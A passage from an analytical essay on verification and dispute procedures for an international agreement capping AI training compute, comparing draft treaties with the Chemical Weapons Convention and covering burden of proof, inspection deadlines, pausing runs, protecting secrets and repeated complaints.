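Negotiators could make purpose part of the ban by writing that no state shall train a general-purpose model above the limit. Country B would then have to prove that the model was general-purpose. Negotiators could instead ban all training above the limit and allow a state to exceed it "if it shows" that its model is specialised, which would put the burden on Country A. The wording "except for weather and medicine" would leave judges to decide who had to prove what, as they did in trade cases. If Country B has the burden, a disguised project can continue when the evidence is inconclusive. Putting the burden on Country A could deprive patients of a useful model because its developer kept poor records.

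Someone also has to decide which purposes qualify. In the draft from Scher and colleagues, the technical staff would authorise exceptions and either the United States or China could veto them. *If Anyone Builds It* would require a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. A veto could let one country block a rival's cancer research, while a vote could let the majority approve a run that a great power considered dangerous. The Scher draft leaves medical and climate research unrestricted only if it does not advance general abilities.

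### When a state has to answer, and how fast

Under the CWC, doubt alone is enough to require an answer. The same rule in an AI agreement would invite long lists of questions like Russia's in 2022. Requiring a prima facie case would filter out many of those questions, but it could also shut out an accuser with a sound suspicion and little access. A numerical trigger would need no accuser, because a state would have to explain itself whenever a declared cluster passed 10²⁴ operations, though it would miss hidden clusters and dangerous runs below the limit.

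Sensor alarms would make a poor trigger by themselves. The monitor in Kimpson's experiment raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 1,000 chips would raise about 114 false alarms an hour. A large run uses many chips together, so the agreement could count only alarms that many chips raise at once. But a routine software update might also set off the alarms on all the chips at once.

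Scher and colleagues would give the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the CWC. Country A would have to answer by day 17 instead of day 22, leaving the panel 18 days instead of 13 before the run ended. With 10,000 chips, however, the run would take only about three and a half days, so it would end before an explanation was due under either deadline. Shortening the deadlines further would produce careless answers, so for the largest data centres, an agreement would need an automatic pause or notice before training.

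### Who finds the facts and who votes

Inspectors from a rival country have a strong motive to search thoroughly, but also to find fault. Permanent international staff would be more neutral, but they depend on member states for money and access. For challenge inspections, Scher and colleagues would require both the accuser and the accused to approve the inspectors. That should make the inspectors' report harder to dismiss, although the accused could reject the best specialists.

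Governments still have to decide how much doubt to accept, whoever finds the facts. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven, because instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements. They did not agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. Daley suggests that states test monitoring methods together before their positions harden, so that they at least agree on what the instruments can detect. If an AI agreement set no standard of proof, governments would have to argue about how much doubt to accept in every dispute.

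Excluding the accuser and the accused from the vote works under the CWC because its Executive Council has 41 members. In the draft from Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would at first be the only members, so a dispute between them would leave no one to vote. Negotiators could add members or send disputes to an independent panel. Either change would make a ruling possible, but the two countries whose participation matters most might refuse to join if others could rule against them. A compromise would let outsiders make findings of fact and leave penalties to the agreement's council, where the United States or China could still block any against itself.

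### What happens to the run

Letting the run continue protects an innocent developer, but the model may be finished before the panel rules. A pause avoids that, and it need not cost much if engineers save the partly trained model and resume later. Baker and colleagues use a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100. At that price, 1,000 idle chips cost $48,000 a day, or $480,000 for a ten-day pause. But delaying a medical model could matter far more than the cost of the idle chips, and a rival could cause such delays on purpose. Country A could also be allowed to finish the run, with the model kept under joint guard until the panel rules. That saves time, but someone might steal the finished model.

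The response could also depend on how strong the evidence is. When findings are ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier ask for clarification, then investigate the site more closely, then use more intrusive methods than the agreement normally allows. They reserve a precautionary pause for extreme cases. This approach spares innocent states a shutdown over a small anomaly, but every step takes time, and a 35-day run leaves little time for them. Scher and colleagues are stricter and would require operators to power off chips whenever the technical staff could not adequately verify their use. Country A could then lose the use of its chips because of weaknesses in the inspectors' own methods.

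Negotiators could also apply the error-cost calculation for the two hypothetical training runs by setting a higher limit above which a complaint would automatically pause a run.

### Protecting secrets

The draft from Scher and colleagues would require logs of access to training data and forbid inspectors to remove storage devices, but the technical staff would share information about declared runs with the United States and China. If Anyone Builds It would keep that information inside the agency unless the agency found a violation. Sharing helps rivals check each other's conclusions, but also copy each other's methods.

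Baker and colleagues would start with automated tests that report only whether a run complies, and release more information only if doubts remain. A yes-or-no test works well for checking whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ operations, but much less well for checking whether a model is really specialised, because a person may have to read the data and use judgement. Secrets are therefore easier to protect when checking a numerical limit than when checking a model's purpose.

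Daley warns that even narrow reports could, over time, reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that a rival could store them and analyse them later with better AI. He wants the inspected state to be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. If states restrict access because they fear spying, they will have more doubts about one another's compliance and ask for more intrusive inspections, which will make the fear of spying worse.

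### Repeating a rejected claim

Once the panel has cleared a country, the agreement could bar a repeat of the same complaint unless the accuser brings evidence that it did not have before. Russia's recycled dossier at the Security Council shows why states might want this rule. It would save the accused from having to answer the same complaint again. If complaints triggered pauses, it would also stop an accuser from using repeated complaints to shut down a data centre.

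The rule works only if somebody can reject a claim. It would not have stopped Russia from repeating its claim after the 2022 Geneva meeting, because that meeting made no finding. The agreement would also have to define new evidence. A better method of analysing old sensor recordings could reveal a hidden run, and a rule that admitted only new recordings would protect the guilty state. But if every new analysis of old data counted, an accuser could bring the claim back as often as it liked. The panel could review the new material privately before asking the accused to answer, which would delay the accuser by a few weeks without burdening the accused.

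A penalty for abuse, like the one in the CWC, would deter less than a bar would, and it would leave a sincere accuser free to try again. Scher and colleagues would cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in any one country, which limits harassment without anyone having to judge the accuser's motives. The cap would also block any further inspection that year, even a justified one.
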